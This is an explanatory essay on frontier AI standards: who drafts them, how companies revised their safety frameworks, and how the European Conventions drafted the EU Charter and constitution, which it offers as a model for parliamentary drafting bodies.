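# Parliamentary and Multistakeholder Bodies for Drafting Frontier AI Standards

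## What frontier AI standards are and who writes them today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Sixteen technology companies accepted a similar definition in Seoul in May 2024, when they signed voluntary safety commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the public AI law and policy database AGORA, covers general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that meets this definition this year may therefore not meet it next year, even if the model has not changed.

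Legislators find a shifting frontier hard to work with, so they tend to define it by a number. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definition still fits.

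One way to write rules for frontier AI models is to use a drafting body, a group that writes a text for someone else to adopt. Some drafting bodies are multistakeholder, with members from companies, civil society groups and academia as well as governments. In others, members of parliament hold most of the seats. Governments can then usually rewrite the text. How much that matters depends partly on the kind of text, because the same demand can take very different forms.

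### One requirement in five kinds of text

Suppose a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, before releasing it.

A *principle* is a statement of aims or values that is too broad to check compliance against without further rules. For example, the safety principle in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, is that AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". A developer can claim to honour that after testing a system for six months or for an afternoon.

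A *standard* is a written specification of what a developer must do or show, precise enough to check. It is voluntary unless a law relies on it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes British government guidance that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a developer has reached a given threshold. An older version of the safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes close to this level of precision. In a passage reprinted in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), Anthropic says it would consider a full assessment due once a model showed a gain on risk-related tests equal to a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power), or once six months of further tuning had accumulated.

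A *code of practice* is a voluntary text that shows companies how to comply with a particular law. The European Commission published one for general-purpose AI in July 2025, to go with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. Signatories promise to evaluate each model by state-of-the-art methods and to report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, before putting it on the market. They also promise to bring in qualified outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for models already known to be comparably safe and for cases where reasonable efforts to find testers have failed. A company can decline to sign and show compliance in some other way, as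 the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

A *law* binds a company whether or not it agrees. Article 55 of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, requires providers of models with "systemic risk" (the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models) to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The article does not specify when these evaluations must happen. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but a recital only guides interpretation and creates no obligation.

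California instead requires every developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and comply with its own framework, which must describe how the company assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of those assessments and their results. These duties are binding, but the statute specifies no particular test and leaves most of their content to the company.

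A *treaty* is an agreement between states that binds only those that ratify it, usually after a vote in the national parliament. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an AI treaty in May 2024, which the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert records as including a testing requirement. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes an article on reliability under which states take measures to assure the safety, security and accuracy of AI systems, and technical standards can fill in the detail. These duties fall on governments, so the treaty would affect companies only through national law. As of March 2026 no signatory had ratified it, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026).

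### The present authors

Companies write most of the detailed rules. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with a published safety framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Pistillo describes the design these frameworks share. Each company names in advance the abilities that would make a model too dangerous without extra protection, then tests for them. If a model has them, the company promises to add safeguards or, if these fall short, to stop scaling and releasing. Critics find many of the thresholds too vague to work as triggers. Pistillo cites OpenAI's phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons of mass destruction, which reasonable readers could apply differently.

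Technical standards committees, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, work by expert consensus and could supply the "standardised protocols" that the AI Act mentions. Regulators also write standards or commission others to write them. The European Commission, for example, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU code. Intergovernmental organisations have mostly produced principles. Of thirteen AI documents issued by the EU, the OECD, the United Nations and similar bodies between 2018 and 2025, Golpayegani and colleagues classed only the AI Act as a regulation. The recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, carry political weight with the governments that adopted them but are not legally binding.

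### When the developer holds the pen

A company that writes a safety framework also adopts, applies and revises it. To study these revisions, Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected all but three of the known public versions from the twelve developers that had published frameworks, along with anything each company had issued to explain its changes. Some companies had published a changelog or an announcement. Anthropic had sometimes published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

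Seven of the companies had revised their frameworks at least once under a new version label. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment was any statement that ties the company to a practice, whether as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly the wording bound them, what they would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Rewording at the same strength did not count. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

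Eight of the pairs came with an explanation, and they contain 392 material changes. The companies identified 140 of these and did not mention 118. For the other 134, they named the general area of the change but not its direction or substance, as when a company writes in its changelog that it is "adjusting" how often it reviews its policy. The share of undisclosed material changes is 64% if vague mentions count as nondisclosure and 30% if they count as disclosure. These figures exclude the other four pairs, all from xAI, because the company explained none of their 88 material changes. They also exclude five Anthropic revisions with redlines, where readers could see every edit.

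Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. On the strict count, 70% of weakenings went undisclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention the areas they loosened about as often as the ones they tightened, but to be vaguer about the direction of the change. This is weaker evidence of concealment than the strict count alone suggests, and Zhu makes no claim about motive.

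Some individual changes are large. Anthropic dropped its fourfold trigger in version 3.0 of its policy. The announcement gave the timetable for the new periodic risk reports that replaced the trigger but did not mention the removal. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access"; the next version of its policy kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog covers the change. Meta did plainly disclose that its rule for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", but nobody outside Meta had any say in the decision.

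A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and a sample of the rest. AI models then ran three kinds of reliability check. In the first, the same model repeated the coding three times without seeing earlier answers. The runs agreed closely with one another on which changes were material but differed from Zhu's codes on what counted as a vague mention. Zhu reviewed the 249 disputed rows, and fresh copies of the model then coded them blind, which led to changes in 37. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They matched Zhu almost perfectly on materiality. On disclosure, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

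The re-examination cut the lenient figure from 53% to 30%, while the strict figure fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict figure is therefore more robust, if one accepts that a vague mention tells the reader too little. The finding that changes mostly weaken commitments held up in every check. But no human other than Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, coded anything independently. Anthropic made all the models used as coders, and its own two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes.

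These revisions matter more now that governments rely on the frameworks. California's law requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, and signatories of the EU code must send the AI Office each update with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu points out that a general description satisfies both requirements, and proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. This would make revisions visible, but companies would still decide what to change and could lower their own legal obligations by editing their frameworks.

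When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training unilaterally, it argued that a single firm could keep only more modest commitments and that the remaining risks needed action by the whole industry. That argument supports having rules that no single developer writes.

### From mandate to adoption

A drafting body divides among several parties the work a company does alone. This work has six stages, and the OECD's recommendation went through all of them in about a year. The first is the *mandate*, in which an authority decides that it wants a text and sets the drafters' scope. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group to work out principles for AI. Next, somebody allots the *seats*. The OECD's group had more than 50 members, from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities. The group then did the *drafting* in four meetings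 between September 2018 and February 2019.

The *hand-over* came next, when the group delivered its final document and lost control of it. *Renegotiation* is any later stage at which governments or companies can alter the text. At the OECD, the committee turned the experts' document into a draft recommendation, consulted other parts of the organisation and approved the result in March 2019. *Adoption* gives the text its official standing, and the OECD's ministers adopted the recommendation that May. A treaty also needs ratification before it binds anyone.

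If governments can reopen every line of a draft in the final negotiation, a seat for a legislator or a campaign group may be worth little more than a chance to speak. But a finished draft still constrains governments somewhat, because they have to agree on a replacement. How much it does so depends largely on what applies if they cannot agree, whether that is no rule, the old rule, or the draft itself. Comparing the drafters' text with the text governments adopted, much as Zhu compared one framework with the next, would partly show whether the final negotiation undoes the drafters' work. However, drafters may leave out clauses they expect a government to strike, so a draft that governments adopt unchanged could have been either strong or cautious.

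## How a drafting convention works: the two European Conventions

The EU's governments have twice let a body made up mostly of parliamentarians write the first draft of a basic text. The first body drafted the Charter of Fundamental Rights in 1999 and 2000. The second, the Convention on the Future of Europe, drafted a constitution for the Union in 2002 and 2003. The members worked largely in public, and governments then negotiated on the result. This procedure became known as the convention method. Until then, treaty changes had come from intergovernmental conferences (IGCs), where governments negotiate behind closed doors and each has a veto.

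### The Charter of Fundamental Rights

In June 1999 the European Council, the regular summit of the EU's heads of state or government, asked for a draft charter of fundamental rights before December 2000. The leaders planned for the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council (the national ministers who pass EU laws) to proclaim it jointly. They would consider only afterwards whether to give it legal force by putting it into the treaties, so the drafters began without knowing whether the charter would be binding.

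The leaders set out the body's composition and working method that October in an annex to the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (1999). It had 62 members, according to the employment-law service Brightmine (2000). Fifteen represented heads of state or government, one represented the Commission, and 46 were parliamentarians, 30 from national parliaments and 16 from the European Parliament. Roman Herzog, a former president of Germany and of its constitutional court, chaired the body, according to *European Union Charter of Basic Rights*, written by the British campaign group Federal Union while the work was under way.

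Herzog settled disputed points by judging when the first convention's member groups had reached a consensus. Reh and Scholl (2005), in *The Convention on the Future of Europe*, identify this as the model for the second convention's decision rule.

The drafters met with scepticism and little media attention at first, according to a Jacques Delors Institute study, but they finished on time. The leaders had the draft for their meeting in Biarritz in October 2000, and the three institutions proclaimed the Charter at Nice that December, though it became binding only in December 2009. The convention's small steering group, the praesidium, also wrote "explanations" of the articles on its own responsibility, which the second convention later described as an important aid to interpretation.

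This gave the European Parliament a precedent. In October 2000, before the Charter was proclaimed, it asked governments to use the same formula for a European constitution. Piodi (2007) recounts this from the Parliament's archives in *The European Parliament and the proceedings of the European Convention*.

### The Laeken mandate

Governments came round to the idea of a convention after their IGC at Nice in December 2000, which ended in a night of horse-trading and a result that almost everyone found inadequate. Ricard-Nihoul, in *The revision of the European treaties*, quotes Tony Blair, then British prime minister and a strong supporter of bargaining between governments, as concluding that "we can't go on like this". According to Craig (2004), in *Constitutional Process and Reform in the EU*, the Swedish government, which then chaired the Council, listed several possible ways to prepare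 the next treaty in June 2001: an ordinary IGC, a small group of "wise men", or an open forum like the one that had written the Charter. By September the Belgian government, next in the chair, reported "considerable agreement" on a convention.

EU leaders convened the second Convention at Laeken, in Brussels, in December 2001. The European Council's *Laeken Declaration on the future of the European Union* (2001) contains about sixty questions for the new body (Reh and Scholl count 61, while the leader of the Parliament's Socialist group counted 64). They cover the division of powers between the Union and its members, the simplification of EU laws, and democracy and efficiency. The most ambitious question, cautiously worded and placed at the end, is whether simpler treaties "might not lead in the long run to the adoption of a constitutional text".

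The convention could list options, recording how much support each had, or make recommendations if it reached consensus. Its document would be a starting point for an IGC, which would take "the ultimate decisions". Guy Verhofstadt, the Belgian prime minister, hoped for more than a list. According to the Brussels news service Agence Europe, he said that if the leaders had only wanted options, they would have consulted experts in European law.

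Reh and Scholl point to several safeguards in this mandate. The leaders gave the convention one year, required its chairman to report to each of their summits, and chose him and his two deputies themselves. They picked Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president, over objections from smaller countries. The deputies were Giuliano Amato and Jean-Luc Dehaene, former prime ministers of Italy and Belgium.

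### Seats in the plenary and in the praesidium

The EU then had 15 member states and 13 candidates for membership. Each of these 28 countries sent one government representative and two national parliamentarians.

| Members | EU states and institutions | Candidate countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman and vice-chairmen | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Government representatives | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| National parliamentarians | 30 | 26 | 56 |
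| Members of the European Parliament | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Commission representatives | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **66** | **39** | **105** |

Parliamentarians held 72 of the 105 seats, or 69%. The candidate countries took full part in the debates but could not prevent a consensus among the existing member states. Each full member had an alternate, and thirteen observers represented bodies such as the EU's committee of regional authorities, trade unions and employers' organisations. *Ideology and the Politics of Constitution Making*, a conference paper (Proksch 2007), puts the total at 220 delegates.

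The praesidium, which steered the convention, consisted of the chairman, his two deputies and nine members: three for the governments that held the Council presidency during the convention, and two each for the national parliaments, the European Parliament and the Commission. Parliaments therefore had a third of the praesidium's seats, compared with more than two thirds in the plenary. The candidate countries had no seat until the convention invited one of their delegates, Alojz Peterle of Slovenia, as a guest.

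This mattered because the praesidium wrote the drafts. Elmar Brok, a German member of the European Parliament, warned before the first session that too strong a praesidium would produce a convention "of acclaim" rather than one that worked. Piodi thinks the praesidium had a strong role because the convention was not elected by voters and could not pass laws, so it lacked the governing majority and opposition that organise debate in a parliament.

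A secretariat of about fifteen lawyers, diplomats and officials, led by the British diplomat John Kerr, also helped the praesidium. Many were veterans of earlier IGCs.

Companies and campaign groups had no seats in the convention. The leaders offered them a Forum, a network of organisations that received information and could send in written contributions. Piodi counts 160 participants, including 28 from universities and cultural life and 16 representing economic and social interests. Dehaene organised consultations in eight contact groups on subjects such as the environment and human rights, and the plenary gave them a session in June 2002. The final report of the European Convention's presidency, *Bericht des Vorsitzes des Konvents an den Präsidenten des Europäischen Rates* (2003), records 1,264 contributions to the Forum.

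### Listening, examination, proposal

The convention opened on 28 February 2002 and spent its first months hearing members' general views of what the Union was for, without a draft text. Several members of the European Parliament wanted to start writing at once, but Giscard refused. The sessions showed where members stood. When the praesidium asked in April whether the Union should have more tasks or fewer, only two of 86 speakers wanted to give tasks back to the member states. Kleine (2005) points out in *The Accoucheurs of the Constitutional Treaty*, an early draft of a conference paper, that the long listening phase also gave newcomers to EU affairs time to learn the subject and get to know their colleagues.

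In the *examination* phase, which took up most of the second half of 2002, working groups studied particular problems. The praesidium created six at first, then four more, and finally an eleventh:

- subsidiarity (the principle that the Union should act only where member states cannot do the job as well themselves);
- the Charter, and whether to put it into the treaty;
- the Union's legal personality (its capacity to sign agreements and appear in court in its own name);
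- national parliaments;
- "complementary" powers, where the Union only supports what member states do;
- economic governance;
- external action;
- defence;
- simplification of laws and procedures;
- freedom, security and justice;
- social Europe.

Three smaller "discussion circles" dealt with the Court of Justice, the budget procedure and the Union's revenue.

Members mostly chose their own groups, and the average group had 36 members and met seven times. But the praesidium wrote each group's questions and appointed one of its own members as chair. Twelve delegates from Austria, Finland and Sweden asked that the groups elect their own chairs. Giscard replied that the praesidium would bear their concerns in mind, but praesidium members chaired every later group too.

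The praesidium had also told the groups to set out options and leave the drafting of articles to others. Proksch found that the groups overwhelmingly made recommendations instead, about seventeen per report. The praesidium included roughly three quarters of these in its own proposals. This suggests that ordinary members had real influence, although groups chaired by a praesidium member may simply have learned early what the praesidium would accept.

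The *proposal* phase began in earnest on 6 February 2003, when the praesidium presented the first sixteen draft articles. Members submitted amendments, the plenary debated, and the praesidium revised the articles.

Over the seventeen months, the convention held 26 plenary sessions on 52 days and heard more than 1,800 interventions, about 35 a day. Members submitted 386 written contributions to the whole convention and another 773 to its groups and circles. The praesidium met 50 times and submitted 52 working papers to the plenary. The public could attend all plenary sessions and read all official documents online, but the praesidium met in private. In a poll two months after the opening, only 28% of EU citizens said they had heard of the convention.

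### How options became a constitution

The convention drafted a four-part constitution to replace the existing treaties, though many governments had expected discussion with little result. Craig stresses that nothing in the mandate made this outcome inevitable. The convention could have sent the IGC a set of working papers, or a short basic treaty that left the rest of EU law alone.

Giscard had argued for a single text since his opening speech. He said then that the mandate let the convention offer either options or one recommendation, but that a single proposal with broad consensus behind it would carry "considerable weight and authority". His reasoning was partly tactical, since governments would find it harder to take apart a complete agreed text than to choose from a list of options.

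The members were slower to see drafting a constitution as their job. In July 2002, nineteen of them proposed that the convention ask the Commission to write one. The praesidium unanimously rejected the proposal because the convention would be shirking "its own responsibilities".

Amato's working group on legal personality considered whether the Union should have a single legal personality in place of the separate ones of its component communities. Governments had failed to settle this at previous IGCs because of its possible political implications. Lawyers from the EU institutions and from universities, who agreed on almost everything, advised the group that a single personality would simplify the Union's dealings with other countries and would not by itself shift any powers. Only one member of the group, a French Eurosceptic, objected to its report. The group also recommended merging the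 founding treaties, since there was little reason to keep several of them for one legal person. Kleine argues that treating the issue as a legal one made it less politically contentious.

In September a paper from Kerr's secretariat reviewed the possible forms of a new treaty, and in early October the plenary backed a merger into a single text. On 28 October Giscard presented an outline, soon known as the "skeleton", with headings for every part of a constitution but very little under some of them. The section on the EU's institutions listed articles on their powers without saying what those powers were. Craig thinks the early publication was astute because it gave the working groups a place to put their conclusions and let governments get used to the idea of a constitution while there was still time to answer their complaints.

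In November 2002 the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, and his French counterpart, Dominique de Villepin, took over their countries' seats. Greece, Latvia and Slovenia also sent their foreign ministers early in 2003. In Craig's account, governments had realised that the convention might well produce a constitution and preferred to shape it from inside. The number of parliamentarians stayed the same, but the government representatives were now people who could commit their governments and would probably sit at the IGC afterwards.

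Reh and Scholl conclude that the convention stretched its mandate to the limit but never challenged the leaders' authority. It had to ask them for extra months to finish its work. The Laeken Declaration allowed it to make recommendations, and a full draft treaty can be read as a very long recommendation. Kleine notes, however, that the word is plural, as if nobody had imagined agreement on everything at once.

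### Consensus without votes

At its first informal meeting, in February 2002, the praesidium ruled out votes by the convention. According to the minutes, a vote was not appropriate because the convention was such a mixed body, and members should aim at "consensus or, at least, a substantial majority". This argument has some merit, since Luxembourg had as many seats as Germany and a majority of members might have represented a small minority of Europeans.

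Some members of the European Parliament wanted at least straw polls, to show how much support each idea had. Delegates proposed more than 340 amendments to the draft rules of procedure. They did not get a vote of any kind, but they won some concessions. Alternates could take a fuller part, a significant number of members could have an item put on the agenda, and the chairman had to take members' views into account.

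In practice, Giscard closed each debate by summing it up and picking out the proposals that the praesidium would use in its next draft. No rule defined consensus, so he and the praesidium decided when the convention had reached it. The convention adopted the first two parts of the constitution by consensus on 13 June 2003 and completed the text with the other two on 10 July, according to *Reports on the plenary sessions of the European Convention* (2003) by COMECE, the Catholic bishops' office in Brussels.

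The convention reached consensus without unanimity. Some members could not support the draft but chose not to block it, and four of them wrote a minority report, "Europe of Democracies", which the presidency attached to its own report. Others joined the consensus although they had wanted much more majority voting among governments. Governments could not tell from the consensus text which articles nearly everyone wanted and which had merely met no decisive resistance. If the convention had sent them options instead, it would have had to record the support for each.

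Tsebelis and Proksch (2007), in *The Art of Political Manipulation in the European Convention*, argue that this way of working explains why the Convention produced a constitution at all. A body this large could easily have ended in deadlock. It could also have produced what they call an "anarchic" document, with different majorities prevailing in different parts. They credit Giscard with using three tools to avoid both outcomes.

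One was the *deadline*. Time limits on the whole process restricted how many amendments delegates could make. Kleine reports that members had less than a week to respond to batches of draft articles. They still published nearly 3,000 amendments between February and mid-May 2003, and Agence Europe (2003) counted 1,700 on the third part of the draft alone. The time limits may therefore have done less to keep amendments out than to stop members from reading one another's. Kleine suspects that only the secretariat had an overview of all the amendments, which allowed it to concentrate on majority positions and on proposals with many signatures.

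The praesidium also used *repeated redrafting*. It proposed a text, received amendments, and came back with a new text of its own. Proksch counts more than 6,000 amendment documents, all of which the praesidium treated as suggestions. A delegate could never get an amendment adopted against the praesidium's wishes, however many colleagues agreed.

The third was the *ban on voting*, which left Giscard to define consensus himself. Tsebelis and Proksch add a condition outside his control. If the convention failed, the Nice Treaty would stay in force, and that meant an impasse. A chairman with the same tools might have achieved much less if members had been content with the existing rules.

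### Why the institutions had no working group

The hardest questions were about power: who should choose the Commission's president, how many commissioners there should be, and whether the European Council should have a long-serving president instead of one who changed every six months. No working group dealt with them. The praesidium considered creating one but decided against it to keep control of how the debate was structured, according to its own papers, quoted by Proksch. The broader reason, according to Craig, was that large and small states disagreed so sharply that an early fight over institutions would have overshadowed everything else and might have wrecked the convention. Postponing it let members build agreement on easier subjects first.

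As a result, the Convention dealt with institutions, its most important subject, through a hurried and more closed procedure. The plenary held its first full debate on them in January 2003, when governments were already bargaining outside the Convention. Britain, France and Spain wanted a long-term president of the European Council. In a joint paper that month, Germany accepted this and France in return accepted an elected president of the Commission.

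On 22 April Giscard presented his own proposals to the praesidium and the press at the same time, which angered colleagues who had expected to discuss them first. The praesidium cut them back within a day. The plenary debated the revised version in May and remained deeply divided. The praesidium then left the articles unchanged in its next full draft and consulted the four component groups (governments, European parliamentarians, national parliamentarians and the Commission) separately in early June. The new text had only one plenary, on 11 June, which lasted little more than an hour according to Agence Europe's *After brief plenary devoted to the institutions, Convention Members resume work* (2003). Two days later the convention adopted it by consensus.

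Kleine's *Leadership in the European Convention* (2007) argues that Giscard's influence was limited. The rules of procedure let him shape the form of the outcome and some minor points of content. They did not help him on institutional questions, because the convention had become something like an intergovernmental conference, in which every government had to agree.

The fate of Giscard's April proposals fits this well. A "Congress of the Peoples", one of his favourite ideas, had no powerful government behind it and disappeared. Britain, France, Germany and Spain all backed a long-term president of the European Council, and that proposal survived. Giscard seems to have favoured it too, so its survival is weak evidence of whose influence counted. Craig adds that Giscard was never going to send the IGC institutional articles that the larger states opposed, because they would have failed there.

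The two accounts are mostly compatible. Tsebelis and Proksch explain why the convention produced one coherent text, and Kleine asks who decided the content of the most contested articles. They disagree about whether control of procedure still mattered at the end. Craig finds that the praesidium and the secretariat had considerable power over the final wording of the institutional articles. An earlier paper by Kleine supports this. It shows that in the last weeks the praesidium, having denied the plenary a vote, itself decided by majority vote on packages that Giscard and his deputies had put together. Procedure most likely settled details and timing, within limits that the large governments had set before the text reached the IGC.

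### Article 48 and the conventions that never met

The IGC changed parts of the draft, and governments signed it as a treaty in 2004. After French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005, governments negotiated a replacement, the Lisbon Treaty, without a convention. Yet the Lisbon Treaty revised Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union to make the convention method the ordinary way to change the EU's treaties.

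Under the procedure Ricard-Nihoul describes, a member government, the European Parliament or the Commission can propose a treaty change. The European Council consults the Parliament and the Commission, then decides by simple majority whether to examine the proposal. The Parliament cannot force it to do so. If the European Council agrees, its president calls a convention of national parliamentarians, European parliamentarians, government representatives and the Commission. The convention adopts a recommendation by consensus. An intergovernmental conference then negotiates the changes, which all member states must agree to and ratify. The European Council can skip the convention if the change is too small to justify one, but only with the Parliament's consent.

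Ricard-Nihoul, writing before the article took effect, doubted that the leaders would hurry to use it, because both conventions had taken some control over treaty change away from them. The doubt proved justified when governments needed small amendments soon after the Lisbon Treaty came into force in December 2009 and made them without a convention. The Parliament agreed to do without one for a protocol on extra parliamentary seats in 2010 and for another on Irish concerns in 2012. For a 2011 change that allowed a permanent rescue fund for the euro area, governments used a separate, simplified procedure.

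The Conference on the Future of Europe, which ran from May 2021 to May 2022, was the nearest thing to a new convention. Its plenary included 108 members of the European Parliament, 108 national parliamentarians, and representatives of governments and the Commission. For the first time, it also included ordinary citizens, many of them from four panels of 200 people chosen at random. The plenary decided by consensus and produced 49 proposals with more than 300 measures, some of which would need treaty change. But the governments had insisted beforehand that the Conference fell outside Article 48. It wrote no treaty articles, and no IGC had to follow.

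On the day the conference closed, thirteen of the 27 governments published a paper opposing "unconsidered and premature" attempts to start treaty change. The European Parliament called for a convention the next month, and in November 2023 it narrowly adopted its own detailed treaty amendments. Opening the procedure takes fourteen votes, so if the thirteen all voted against it, every other government would have to vote in favour. By early 2025 the European Council had not put the question to a vote, and no convention had met under Article 48 in the fifteen years since it took effect.

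## How elected legislators take part

Parliamentarians held more than two thirds of the seats in the second European Convention. No body that has drafted an international AI text has come close to giving legislators that share, so most of their influence has come from outside these bodies. A legislator can act when the government settles its negotiating position, during the drafting itself, when a draft goes out for comment, at ratification, and when parliament writes the national law that applies the text.

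### Five points of influence

Before talks begin, a parliament can tell its government what to seek and what to refuse. Danish ministers must present their position on important EU decisions to parliament's European Affairs Committee, and they cannot go ahead if a majority of the committee opposes it. Most parliaments have no such power and can only pass resolutions. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway, but the resolution still mattered because the treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and the administration never submitted it.

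A mandate can restrain a negotiator but cannot make an unwilling government negotiate. According to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told a congressional hearing in January 2026 that "we continue to push back against global AI governance" at the United Nations, the G7 and elsewhere.

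Legislators with seats in the drafting body can influence the text before governments commit to a wording. Their influence depends on who writes the successive drafts, as members of the European Convention found when the praesidium chose among their amendments. Governments also decide whether to convene such a body, and seats are scarce. At the Convention in 2002, each national parliament had two. The British Parliament sent one Labour and one Conservative member, so smaller parties had at best an alternate. In a parliament with eight parties, most would have no seat, although any of them might be in government when the text needs ratifying.

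Governments give up much less when legislators only comment on a draft, because the drafters don't have to change anything in response. An assembly can deliver a formal opinion, as the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly did on the AI treaty, or members can write to the drafters, as members of the European Parliament did about the EU code of practice. Comments carry more weight if they include wording that a sympathetic government can adopt, or if they come from people who may later vote on ratification. But parliaments often receive a text when governments have nearly finished it, and a committee with few staff then has to read it alongside everything else on its agenda.

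A parliament's strongest power over a treaty is to refuse ratification. In July 2012 the European Parliament voted by 478 to 39 against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the EU and 22 of its member states had signed that January, and the agreement never took effect. But a parliament that votes after negotiations end can usually only accept or reject the text. Where the government has a majority, its own members seldom reject a treaty their ministers have signed. In Britain the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against the treaty, but the law does not guarantee a debate or a vote.

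This power also covers only treaties. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations and the Seoul commitments needed no ratification. For such texts, parliaments can only check afterwards whether governments do what they promised. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, described a similar role for the 2026 AI summit in India, saying that parliaments are pivotal to holding governments "accountable for the commitments made at summits like this one".

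In national law, legislators write the text themselves. Broad treaty duties leave them room to specify tests, penalties and a regulator, and they can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a statute. However, governments with a majority tend to control which bills get time for debate. A national law's reach depends partly on how companies respond. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, told British parliamentarians in February 2026 that Meta does not build separate models for different countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. One country's rules could therefore change a model for everyone, if that country's market is too valuable for the company to leave.

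### What parliaments have asked for together

The IPU began working on AI at its October 2023 assembly in Angola, where interested delegates started a debate on it, according to an IPU paper in the Danish Parliament's *Dansk Interparlamentarisk Gruppes bestyrelse 2024-25*. In 2024 the IPU adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons and AI, and unanimously adopted another on AI's effects on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. These resolutions do not bind member parliaments or their governments.

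More than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries met in Malaysia in November 2025 to turn the second resolution into a programme. The IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) calls for governments and companies to agree quickly on safety measures and to set "red lines" for AI. Most of its thirteen recommendations concern domestic work, such as training members, finding independent sources of expertise and giving parliamentary committees a mandate to scrutinise AI. One is to engage with international and multistakeholder talks on AI governance. The delegates did not ask for seats in any body that would draft the red lines.

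In *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Inter-Parliamentary Union's committee on democracy and human rights, meeting in Istanbul on 18 April 2026, called on parliaments to ensure that their perspectives "are represented in the development of international norms and standards on AI". It did not specify who would represent parliaments or whether those representatives would have a vote. The committee also counted more than 60 parliaments that had taken significant action on AI by passing laws, holding inquiries or setting up special committees.

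At a panel during the same assembly, the Canadian MP Michelle Rempel Garner complained that industry leaders controlled most of the debate about regulation, Aydın (2026) reported. Sophio Kiladze, a former Georgian MP who chairs the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, worried that the technology changes before a law can be drafted. Miki Yamada, a Japanese MP, pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in 2023 to create international rules for advanced AI systems. Its group of supporters has grown to 66 countries and regions, but governments ran the process.

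The IPU's 2026 webinar series also included one on the most serious dangers of AI. *Extreme risks from AI* lists four: AI-enabled cyberattacks, including on nuclear command and control; help for non-experts in making biological or chemical weapons; manipulation on a scale that undermines democracy; and the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. The IPU argues that elected members should be involved because the limit of acceptable risk is a judgement about what a society will accept, which experts cannot make on its behalf. The billed speakers included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives who had co-sponsored a bill on oversight of advanced AI.

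In October 2026 the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance note on parliaments' main concerns about AI and the support they need. Knowledge seems to be the most pressing need. UNDP's *Parliaments at the heart of governing responsible AI*, which draws on its work with parliaments in over 60 countries, reports that members lack the literacy and confidence to question AI systems. The IPU's members have also asked for independent expertise, regular exchanges with other parliaments and a shared AI platform to help with scrutiny and legislative drafting. Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of individual legislators, lists actions members can take with their existing powers, including strict data protection rules, guidelines on transparency and cooperation with research institutions.

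All this may make parliaments better at overseeing their own governments, but none of it put a legislator's wording into an international text.

### Congress and the summit with China

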